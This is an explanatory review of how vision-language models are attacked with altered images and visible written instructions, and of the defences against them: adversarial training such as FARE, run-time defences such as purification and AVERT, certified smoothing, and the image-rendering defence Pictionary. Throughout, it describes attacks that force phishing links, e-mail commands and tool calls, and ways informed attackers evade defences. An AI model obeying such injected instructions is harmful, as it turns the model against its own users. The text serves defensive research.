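In ordinary training, a program shows the model an image, computes a number called the loss that measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training adds an attack before each adjustment:

minimise over θ:  average over images x of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

subject to:  |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f is the model, θ its weights, y the correct answer, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner search (the maximum) keeps the weights fixed and takes a few gradient steps to look for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer update (the minimum) then keeps the perturbed image fixed and changes the weights to improve the model's performance on it. The next inner search uses the updated model, so the training images continue to target its current weaknesses.

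The inner search has to be short because it runs for every training image. The studies below used two to ten steps, while an attacker can run thousands on one image. A model can therefore do well in training and still have weaknesses that the short search missed.

Even a short search adds a lot of computation, often five to ten times that of normal training, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Double Visual Defense*. Earlier researchers had avoided most of this extra computation by briefly retraining an already trained encoder.

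### Why class labels distort the encoder

The finished encoder was usually CLIP's. CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, trained so that a photo and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. To classify a photo, one writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photo's vector.

TeCoA, a method that another research group published in 2023, applies adversarial training to this task. It uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. For an altered photo z whose correct caption is t_y, the loss is

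L = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / sum over all classes k of exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

The loss is small when the altered photo is closer to the correct caption than to the others.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two flaws in using this encoder in a vision-language model. First, the loss uses only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so the training can distort the vectors for everything else. After TeCoA training at a budget of 4/255, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 75%, but its accuracy at recognising car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%.

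Second, the cosine depends only on a vector's direction, so the training can change the vector's length arbitrarily. Models such as LLaVA also use the length, so their language models then receive input unlike any they were trained on.

### How FARE keeps the old features

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method called FARE, which needs neither labels nor captions. Its loss is

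L(φ, x) = maximum over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

subject to:  |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where φ_orig is the original encoder and φ is the copy in training. Each round has three steps:

1. The original encoder computes the vector of the unaltered photo x, which serves as the target.
2. The inner search looks for an altered photo z whose vector in the new encoder is as far from the target as possible.
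3. The outer update changes the new encoder's weights to bring that vector back towards the target.

The unaltered photo is also within the budget, so if the loss is close to zero, the new encoder must give ordinary photos almost the same vectors as the original encoder does. A developer can then swap the new encoder into a finished vision-language model without retraining the projection or the language model.

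This also deals with the first flaw of TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between a photo x and any caption can change by at most

2 × ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖ / ‖φ_orig(x)‖

which holds even for captions that played no part in the training. On unaltered ImageNet photos, the average squared distance from the original vectors was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

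FARE also takes little compute. CLIP's original training went through 400 million images 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion passes. FARE goes through ImageNet twice with ten search steps per image, for a total of roughly 26 million passes, or about 0.2% as many. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders.

| Encoder and training budget | Average score, unaltered images | Average score, 4/255 attack | Questions about text in photos, unaltered |
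|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 37.1% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 20.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 27.6% |

The averages mix CIDEr caption scores with percentages of correct answers, so they are only a rough index. FARE beat TeCoA on both measures when both used the same budget. Still, even the most resistant version scored only 26.3 under attack, compared with 65.0 on unaltered images, so a third party who merely wants LLaVA to get a picture wrong will often succeed.

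### Were stealthy attacks "no longer possible"?

Schlarmann and colleagues made a much stronger claim about third parties who try to make a model output a particular sentence. They wrote that with their encoder, stealthy attacks on users through manipulated images were "no longer possible".

The test used six target sentences, including a phishing link and an e-mail command, with 25 photos for each. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded all 150 times, whether the limit on changes to each pixel was 2/255 or 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either limit. With FARE trained at 2/255, it succeeded three times out of 150 when the attacker used 4/255.

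The attack was strong, running for 10,000 steps per image. When the researchers used 500 steps at 2/255, they got the undefended model to produce the sentence in only 59.3% of cases, so a weaker test would have made any defence look better than it was.

Even so, zero successes in 150 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, which may be enough for an attacker who publishes only the images that work.

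A bigger problem for the claim is that the protection weakens as the perturbation budget grows. Wang and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA that used the 4/255 FARE encoder, making 60 attempts at each budget. No attempts succeeded at 4/255, one succeeded at 8/255, and 39 (65%) succeeded at 16/255.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that attacks on FARE already largely succeeded at 8/255. They ran twice as many attack steps as Wang and colleagues, and they retrained FARE for 336×336-pixel images instead of 224×224, which gives the attacker 2.25 times as many values to change. Either difference could explain why their attacks did better.

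Later attacks on honest users and web agents often use 8/255 or 16/255. Schlarmann and colleagues could reply that such changes are no longer stealthy, since they thought an attentive user might notice even 4/255, but nobody may be watching when an agent opens a page. The claim was fair for the model, sentences and budgets tested, but too broad to cover third parties in general.

This resistance also doesn't extend to attackers with easier goals. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports attacks on systems that find the best caption for a photo. At 4/255, the strongest attack on a FARE encoder moved the attacker's caption into the top five for 82.7% of photos and to first place for 42.3%. Differences between the encoders may also have contributed to these results.

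FARE makes attacks harder for people who can't get the weights of the encoder in use. Images that Schlarmann and colleagues computed on OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder reduced the caption score of an undefended LLaVA from 115.5 to 25.5. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images, about as well as on ordinary ones. An attacker who knows about the swap can compute images on the FARE encoder instead, since its weights are public. A company that trained its own version and kept the weights secret would be better protected.

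### Building in resistance from the start

FARE takes its training targets from an encoder that was not trained to resist attacks. The new encoder can be swapped in because it stays close to the original, but Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness also limits how resistant it can become. The alternative is to train an encoder adversarially from the start, on huge numbers of captioned web images, and then train a vision-language model around it.

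Wang and colleagues trained an image encoder this way in 2025, using a search that altered each image so that it seemed to match the wrong captions. The training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and most of it used small 112×112-pixel images to save time. On ordinary COCO photos, LLaVA had a caption score of 120.1 with this encoder, close to the 121.7 it reached with the original CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 100.1, compared with 52.8 with FARE. Part of this advantage may come from their encoder being larger than FARE's.

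Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison in June 2026, using a publicly available encoder that had similar web-scale adversarial training and was the same size as CLIP's. The table gives averages over two caption collections and four sets of questions, with attacks at 8/255.

| LLaVA with | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
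| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale adversarial encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the other parts | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The web-scale encoder beat FARE on attacked images by 28 points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. It also did better on ordinary images and suppressed attacks designed to make the model output a particular sentence.

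These scores come from a strong attack, which runs several searches with different correct answers and then attacks the images that resisted again, using more precise arithmetic. When Malik and colleagues used a single search instead, FARE's caption score under attack was 39.0 rather than 13.0. A stronger attack might lower the other scores too.

They conclude that training on image–text pairs is decisive and that scale alone isn't enough. Part of their evidence is that an encoder trained adversarially on only ImageNet's labels did worse than FARE under attack. But that encoder was also smaller and trained on far less data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions.

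Two larger encoders offer a better clue. They had web-scale adversarial training on captions and then more on ImageNet. Their caption scores under attack were only 32.9 and 34.4, compared with 41.6 for the smaller encoder. The extra training on a narrow set of labels seems to have done harm, much as it did with TeCoA.

### A fragile encoder ruins the training

Adding attacked images only in the last stage of training made LLaVA much worse at ordinary tasks and gave it no protection against the strong attack. Malik and colleagues tested this approach, which a developer might try on a finished model, by keeping the original CLIP encoder and updating the projection and the language model. The average caption score on ordinary images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strong attack, both scores were zero.

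Wang and colleagues had the same experience and report that their model completely crashed. A plausible explanation is that the inner search can push a fragile encoder's vectors almost anywhere. The language model then has to learn from vectors with little reliable information about the picture, and training cannot restore what the encoder has lost.

The same training helped a little when the encoder was already resistant, as the last row of the table shows. It helped most when the encoder stayed fixed. Letting the encoder change during this stage reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Resistance therefore has to begin in the encoder, and developers who want it should plan for it before they train the rest of the model.

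### How many attacks would justify the cost?

Suppose a share a of the images a model reads are hostile and the rest are ordinary. If only the average score matters, a more resistant encoder is worth having when

a > loss on ordinary images / (loss on ordinary images + gain on attacked images)

In the tests by Malik and colleagues, FARE lost 12.8 caption points on ordinary images and gained 11.9 on attacked ones, so more than half of all images would have to be hostile for the gain to outweigh the loss. For questions, the threshold is 30%. The web-scale encoder lowers both thresholds to a little over 9%, but that is still a far higher share of hostile images than any normal service is likely to receive. Adversarial training of the model's other parts adds so little that the gain would outweigh the loss only above 68% for captions and 36% for questions.

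Average accuracy therefore can't justify adversarial training for most systems. The argument for it has to be that a forced phishing link or e-mail command does much more harm than a slightly worse caption. If one forced command does 1,000 times as much damage as one ordinary mistake, a small number of attacks could be enough to justify the training.

The same training may also help prevent jailbreaks, which would give developers another reason to use it. In a jailbreak test at 16/255, which Schlarmann and colleagues call preliminary, LLaVA gave harmful output for 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. Without an altered image, the counts were 12 and 13. A developer who adopts a resistant encoder to stop jailbreaks would also protect honest users from images altered by third parties.

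### What the model stops seeing

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images varies by task. FARE at 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy at identifying aircraft models from 31.8% to 22.0%, and its accuracy on satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also made more mistakes when asked whether an object was in a picture. But its score on the VizWiz questions from blind people hardly changed in the tests by Malik and colleagues (43.6% with CLIP and 43.7% with FARE). That is encouraging, because blind people are among those with most to lose from a hostile image. However, "unanswerable" is a common correct answer in VizWiz, so some loss of detail may not show in the score.

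Some loss of faint detail is unavoidable. If a blank page and the same page with very pale writing differ by no more than 8/255 in any pixel value, the image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both. FARE at 4/255 therefore trains the encoder to give the halfway image the original vectors of both pages. The encoder can't match both, so the training pushes it to treat the two pages alike.

Normal print has much more contrast, so this argument doesn't explain why FARE made LLaVA worse at reading. The cause may be FARE's narrow training data. A model using Wang and colleagues' web-scale encoder answered 45.1% of questions about text in photos correctly, compared with 46.1% with the original CLIP and 27.1% with FARE. When the team trained the whole model against attacks at 8/255, the figure dropped to 38.9%, but attacks at 16/255 made the model produce the target sentence only 3.3% of the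 time. Better training has reduced the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but not removed it.

Researchers are still working on more efficient ways to reduce it. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method that limits how far each image's vector may drift during training. The limit for each image depends on how the original text encoder responds.

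### Do leading models use it?

There appears to be no public account of a leading commercial model being trained this way. Malik and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and a version of OpenFlamingo, both far weaker than the models most people use in 2026.

The same transferred perturbations failed on both commercial models and the open models that Chen and colleagues tested, so their failure on commercial models doesn't show that those models were trained to resist altered images.

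Computing costs alone wouldn't stop a company from trying FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues say can also be applied to a finished model. A company might worry more about quality, because customers use leading models to read dense documents and screenshots, and a drop in reading ability like the one in LLaVA would be hard to accept. Nobody has published how large the drop would be in a leading model.

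### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kind of image change searched for during training. All the methods above limit how much each pixel value may change, so they don't directly cover a large patch, an unusual camera angle or a different style of picture. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that adversarial training could also improve robustness to natural variation of this kind, though often with trade-offs.

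Adversarial training is even less able to stop an instruction written as readable text in the image. Black letters on a white page change some pixel values by the full 255 steps, and the encoder makes no mistake when it reads them. FARE trains the new encoder to preserve the original's features for unaltered images, including those that let the model read. A perfect FARE encoder would therefore pass a stranger's written command to the language model as faithfully as any other text.

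A developer can make an image encoder resist misleading text in images by giving up its ability to read. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies the parts of CLIP that carry information about text in images and switches them off without retraining. On photos with misleading words added, this improved accuracy by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on ordinary photos fell by less than 1%. Such an encoder could suit a model that classifies skin lesions, a use tested in the paper, but it would be useless for reading receipts or web pages.

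Training a model to resist small changes may even lead attacks to produce written words in the image. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most resistant models at 16/255, parts of the target sentence began to appear as visible letters in the altered pictures. The search was not designed to produce text, but easier ways of changing the model's answer no longer worked.

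## Can altered images be cleaned or detected at run time?

Run-time defences act on each image as it arrives. Unlike adversarial training, which takes planning and can make a model worse at reading, they don't change the model's weights, so a developer can add one to a finished model and replace it if it fails. Several of them stop nearly every attack by someone who doesn't know they are there. Attackers who know about them succeed much more often, and the defences that come with a mathematical guarantee cover only very small changes to an image.

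### Compression and random noise

The easiest defence is to damage every image slightly before the model reads it. One way is JPEG compression, which splits a picture into small blocks and rounds away fine detail in each. Another is to add random noise, which moves each pixel value up or down by an unpredictable amount. The attacker's changes to the image are tuned to exact pixel values, so either treatment may spoil them while leaving the picture recognisable. In early tests by Bailey and colleagues, however, some hostile patches still worked after a good deal of both.

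Malik and colleagues got better results with noise in 2026. In their tests, LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder scored close to zero under strong attack. Adding noise to each image raised those scores to about the level of models with adversarially trained encoders, and scores on ordinary images hardly fell.

The linear model from the first section can't explain this, because in that model noise would leave the attacker's shift in place and add a small random one. Malik and colleagues found that noise moved the encoder's vectors for attacked images much further than those for ordinary images, and mostly back towards where they had been before the attack. The cosine similarity between the vectors of an attacked image and its unaltered original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Attacked images therefore seem to be unstable, in that a small disturbance can undo the attack.

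In the basic test, the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what happens to the image before the model reads it. (Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting, although the attacker can read the weights.) They also tried an attacker who expects noise and looks for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy copies:

maximise over δ:  average over random noise z of L(f(x + δ + z), y)

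Noise still helped considerably, but Malik and colleagues report that the improvement does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. They therefore recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers with less knowledge.

They also tested giving the model a written warning that the image might have been altered. Earlier researchers had found such warnings useful against a weaker attack. The warnings made little difference against a strong attack when the model had an ordinary encoder.

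### Redrawing the image or masking parts of it

Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into a realistic picture step by step. The defence adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, and the model then restores the picture. It fills in lost detail with whatever looks plausible, which is fine for grass but not for the small print on a receipt, where the exact characters matter.

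Nguyen and colleagues found that purification stopped every attack in their main tests on four open models, including Qwen2-VL. But it reduced Qwen2-VL's score on questions about documents from 93.3 to 14.0 and on questions about charts from 83.6 to 18.4. Its score on a general test of image understanding fell only from 85.1 to 82.7. Purification also made the model take almost seven times as long per image. It might suit a service that describes holiday photos, but it loses too much accuracy on documents for one that reads invoices.

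A more selective approach is to hide the parts of the image that the attack depends on. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) slid a window along the sequence of image vectors inside a model and replaced the vectors in the window with zeros. The attack still worked at most positions, but its success rate dropped sharply at a few narrow stretches, so it relied on a small share of the vectors.

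Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), gives each image vector eⱼ a score:

sⱼ = ‖ gradient of ‖h‖ with respect to eⱼ ‖

Here h is the language model's last internal vector before it generates the first word of its answer. The score measures how strongly a small change to one image vector would affect the length of h. GTM sets the highest-scoring image vectors to zero, and the model answers using the rest.

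Zhang and colleagues prove that their score ranks the vectors in nearly the same order as the attacker's loss would, if the attack works and the model behaves almost linearly nearby. A score based on the probability of the first word fails when the attacker's sentence starts with the same word as the model's normal answer, because the gradient then mostly reflects why the model would have chosen that word anyway.

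GTM is fast, adding about 19% to the average time per image in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. But it masks vectors in every image, and in an ordinary image the most influential vectors may contain the answer. When Nguyen and colleagues masked 5% of the vectors, Qwen2-VL's score for questions about web pages fell from 60.7 to 36.8.

### How AVERT decides when to intervene

Nguyen and colleagues designed a defence, AVERT, to repair an answer only if it looks as though an attack produced it. When they tested ECSO, a defence in which the model checks whether its own answer is harmful, 73% to 90% of attacks still succeeded because most of the forced answers looked harmless.

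AVERT works inside the language model's attention heads, the components through which each word draws on the rest of the input. In every head, each image token has a value vector, and a word receives a weighted average of these vectors. An attack that adds the same vector to all of them therefore reaches every word, whatever the weights. When the researchers removed this shared component from attacked images, 90% of one kind of attack and 54% of another stopped working, compared with only 8% when they removed a random direction.

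To measure the shared component exactly, one needs the unaltered original, which a deployed system doesn't have. AVERT estimates it by comparing each image with statistics from 273 ordinary ones, in four steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual, and AVERT records the outputs of every attention head.
2. For each head, AVERT finds the directions in which these outputs deviate most from those for ordinary images. One is the shift in the average output, adjusted for how much ordinary images vary. The others are the directions u with the largest ratio λ(u) = (energy of this input along u) / (average energy of ordinary inputs along u).
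3. AVERT recalculates the probability of the answer, first with those directions removed from the image's value vectors, and then with the user's question replaced by unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?"
4. If either test raises an alarm, the model answers again with the directions removed. Otherwise the user gets the original answer unchanged.

The two tests use these scores:

collapse = average over the three worst-affected tokens of [ log p(token) − log p(token, directions removed) ]

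independence = average over the first four tokens and three unrelated questions of [ log p(token | unrelated question) − log p(token | user's question) ]

In one example, an altered street scene made Qwen2-VL write about zebras when the user asked for a category. Removing the suspicious directions made the three worst-affected tokens about 370 times less likely on average, which is a collapse score of 5.91. The threshold was 3.59, or about 36 times less likely. The zebra answer also remained suspiciously likely under unrelated questions. On the second attempt, the model called the picture a street scene.

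The independence test is best suited to attacks that force the same output whatever the user asks. It should help less when an image makes the model answer the question properly and then add a link, because the first words of the output depend on the question. The collapse test apparently catches most of those cases, since attacks that add a malicious link got past AVERT at most 1.8% of the time on any of the four models.

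### What users gain and lose

The main tests covered forced sentences, leaked questions, spam, malicious links and unauthorised tool calls. The attackers knew the model's weights but not the defence. Utility in the table is the share of its ordinary score that a model keeps, averaged over thirteen benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Purification: attacks / utility | GTM: attacks / utility | AVERT: attacks / utility |
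|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 0% / 68.5% | 1.8% / 90.4% | 0.6% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0% / 67.5% | 0.6% / 91.2% | 0.2% / 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 90.1% | 0% / 89.3% | 0.1% / 80.3% | 0.1% / 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0% / 69.1% | 0.1% / 95.4% | 0.3% / 98.5% |

Purification seems to damage LLaVA less, but this older version could hardly read documents even without it. AVERT combines low attack success with high utility on all four models, and the gap in utility is large enough to matter to users. It loses utility mainly on long, open-ended answers, which it flags more often.

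These models are small, with seven to thirteen billion parameters, and anyone can download them. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, AVERT reduced the average success rate of forced-output attacks from 95.2% to 1.7%. One kind of attack, which made the model output a fixed sentence and used a perturbation budget of 64/255, still succeeded 20% of the time.

Most of AVERT's alarms would be false in normal use. On development data, it flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of ordinary answers. If one image in a thousand carried a successful attack, there would be about 52 false alarms for every real one. That rate would be intolerable in a filter that refused flagged requests, but AVERT only makes the model answer again, so a false alarm delays the answer and may make it somewhat worse. On average, the model takes 2.13 times as long per image with AVERT as without it.

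Stopping the attacker's message doesn't guarantee that the user gets a good answer. Nguyen and colleagues had another model judge whether the repaired answers properly addressed the user's question. With AVERT, they did for 60% to 70% of attacked images, depending on the model tested. Purification did better, at 69% to 83%. In one case, the user asked about the breed of a dog in a photo of a baseball player. After purification, the model correctly replied that there was no dog. With AVERT, it no longer gave the attacker's answer, but it said the dog was a dachshund.

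### When the attacker knows about AVERT

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked AVERT with full knowledge of how it works, though only on Qwen2-VL and with a budget of 16/255. Their first strategy was to look for an image that forces the target answer y* both before and after the repair:

minimise over δ:  −log p(y* | x + δ) − log p(y* | x + δ, directions removed)

Attackers who knew about the defence succeeded 25.8% of the time with images designed to work for many questions and 22.9% of the time with a separate image for each question, compared with 0.6% for attackers who did not know about it.

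The second strategy added a penalty for setting off either alarm. It never succeeded with the many-question images and succeeded 14.6% of the time with the others. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off, since evading the tests also weakens the attack. That may be right, but the same images rarely worked even on the undefended model (0% and 16.7%), so the search may have had too many goals to meet at once. An attacker who knows about the alarms can still choose the first strategy, and a better search might do better than either strategy. The 25.8% is therefore a minimum for what an informed attacker can achieve under those conditions.

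Nguyen and colleagues aimed these attacks only at their own defence. The zeros for purification and the low rates for GTM come from images made to fool an undefended model, so they don't show which defence would hold up best against an attacker who had studied it. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, write that purification remains vulnerable to stronger attackers. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, state that researchers have broken most defences that lack a proof.

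A test in which the attacker doesn't know the defence still helps predict how well that defence will handle hostile images already in circulation. Someone who spreads such images across the web can't know which defence each visitor's model uses, and may not bother to defeat a rare one. But once a popular product adopts a defence, attackers have a reason to study it, and tests with informed attackers then predict its performance better.

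Secrecy is also hardest to maintain with open models, where AVERT would help most. Computed images rarely force exact output from closed models unless the attacker has a closely related model. With an open model, the attacker can read the weights, run a published defence and practise against it. A developer could keep the reference images and thresholds private, but attackers could probably estimate them from ordinary photos.

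### A guarantee that doesn't depend on secrecy

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about it. Suppose a classifier has to sort images into categories. The defence makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common category. If that category wins a share p of the votes, where p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than the certified radius R can alter the result:

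R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so a small alteration to the image can't change many votes.

The received image may already be hostile. But if the unaltered original lies within the radius, the system would have given it the same answer, so the attack has failed.

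With σ = 0.25 and 99% agreement, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. This is a Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224-pixel colour image by just 1/255 gives a distance of

√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.52

So the certificate doesn't cover even the smaller of the two budgets that Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023. If the attacker changed some values by 4/255 and left the rest alone, the certificate would cover changes to about 1,400 values, less than 1% of those in the image. An attack outside the certified radius may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

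More noise gives a larger radius if the votes still agree. With 99% agreement, covering a change of 4/255 to every pixel value would require a σ of about 2.6. That is more than twice the full range of a pixel value, and so much noise would make any picture unrecognisable. High resolution makes the problem worse, because the distance grows with the number of pixels while the formula for the radius stays the same. On an 896×896-pixel image, changing every value by only 1/255 gives a distance of about 6.1.

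The number of copies also limits the radius, because the system can only estimate p from them. If 100 copies all agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 1.6, just enough to cover a change of 1/255 to every pixel value in a 224×224 image.

### Certificates for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in sentences, so noisy copies of the same image may produce hundreds of differently worded answers with no clear majority. Seferis and colleagues solve this by having a second language model sort the answers into groups. The groups can be harmful and harmless answers, a robot's possible commands, or sentences with the same meaning.

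The sorting model makes mistakes, so they correct for its error rate e. If there are two groups and mistakes are equally likely in either direction, an observed share q corresponds to a true share of

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If q is above one half and e is below one half, p is at least as large as q. The developer can then use q in place of p to get a valid but cautious radius without knowing the exact value of e.

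In their experiments on LLaVA 1.6, they certified only that answers to harmful requests stayed harmless. Grouping answers by meaning would be more useful for an honest user, because an answer with a harmless-looking phishing link could still be certified as harmless. They found that 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000 and took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre chips, while 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds.

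Xia and colleagues certify the vision encoder instead of the answer. They average the encoder's vectors over many noisy copies and prove a lower limit on how similar the result stays to the vector of the unaltered image:

cosine similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − d/σ) − 1

Here d is the Euclidean size of the perturbation, and S measures how well the original encoder's vectors withstand noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, with S = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the similarity stays above 0.5 as long as d is below about 0.41. The same protection applies whatever the user asks, and the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. But a similarity of 0.5 is low enough that the model could still give a different answer, and the guarantee doesn't cover the text the language model writes. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole process from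 image to answer remains difficult.

An attacker may also be able to change text and image together. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that separate certificates for text and image don't guarantee robustness when both change, and they derive a joint certificate that does. They applied it to a safety filter, where the attacker could add words to the request and alter the picture. When the attacker could add one token, the average certified image radius was 3.76.

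That radius looks far better than 0.58, but the filter doesn't use a majority vote. It flags a request as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000. The radius is then

R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.000046))

With σ = 1 and half the copies flagged, this gives 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give zero. The certificate guarantees only that an unsafe request stays flagged. Honest users also need harmless requests to get through, and such a low threshold could make it easier for a third party to trigger false alarms with an altered photo. Certification is also slow, taking about 156 seconds per input for the image alone and 500 seconds for the full joint certificate.

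Writing instructions into an image changes it by far more than any of these radii. Turning just 500 white pixels black to form letters changes 1,500 colour values by the full range, a distance of about 39.

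## What stops instructions and traps that are visible in an image?

Defences against small pixel changes do little against an instruction written in legible text, which a useful model has to be able to read. Developers can train the model not to follow instructions it reads in an image, screen the input for attacks, or limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. In tests up to late 2026, training and screening made attacks succeed less often, sometimes much less often. Limits on the model's actions can come with guarantees, but these don't cover false answers.

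### Models obey pictures less readily than text

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models two conflicting instructions at once, one as text and one as a picture of text. For example, one asked for a sentence about a cat and the other for a sentence about a dog. When given only one instruction, the models followed it almost every time in either form. When given both, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 followed the text about 300 times as often. The other four fell in between.

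Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers suspect that models learn to follow instructions mostly from text. To test this, they compared four open models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, training raised the success rate of instructions injected as text from 2.4% to 69.0%, but the rate for those injected as images rose only from 0% to 4.8%.

They also trained three open models to follow harmless instructions shown as images. The training data contained no attacks, yet attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often afterwards. Today's models therefore seem to resist these attacks partly because they lack training in following instructions shown as images. A developer who trains a model to work through a photographed to-do list, or to operate a program from screenshots, could accidentally teach it to obey instructions in strangers' images too.

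Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tried the same attacks as text and as images on ten models, and switching to images never raised a model's overall attack success rate. DeepKeep found that models which refused an instruction in text could follow it in an image. Particular attacks may still work better as images, but attackers have less reason to switch from text than DeepKeep's finding suggested.

### A defence that helps only with text

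Zhang, Baroian and colleagues built a defence called Pictionary on this difference. The agent's software turns every outside document, e-mail or web page into a picture of its text, black on white, before the model receives it. The user's request and the operator's instructions stay as text. The model can still read the outside material but is less likely to follow instructions in it.

To test Pictionary, the researchers pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven experts who spent 144 hours on the task. They tried every attack on six models, using banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools. In the table, a case counts as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked.

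| Model | Outside material as text | Outside material as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Pictionary helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. It also made two of three models worse at fixing software bugs. The share they fixed fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, since one misread character can ruin an edit. On customer-service tasks, all three models' scores fell by about two points or less. Images cost more to process than text, but the total cost at most doubled in the researchers' measurements.

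As its designers state, the defence "offers no protection" against hostile images, because it moves text to where a hostile image already is. The right-hand column still gives a rough idea of how often a determined attacker can make a model obey plain writing in a picture, from about one case in ten on the two Claude models to nearly every case on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These attackers could choose the words but not their appearance, so the rates may be higher for a third party who makes the whole picture.

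### What developers report about their own models

Developers also train models to give outside material less authority than the user, and publish some measurements of how well this works. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

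TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's separate results for attacks by users and by third parties. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time on the version called Sol. Instructions hidden in material that the model received through a tool succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The two tests differ, so the ratio is only rough, but it suggests that a model can be very good at resisting attacks from its own user and still be noticeably worse at protecting that user from third parties.

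Two newer models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, resist injected instructions better than earlier models from the same companies, according to the commentaries *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* and *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*.

Such figures don't clearly show how well the models handle images. One Anthropic system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, divides its injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use, with no separate category for images. Tests of computer use probably come closest to measuring the danger from visible text in images, because many agents work from screenshots.

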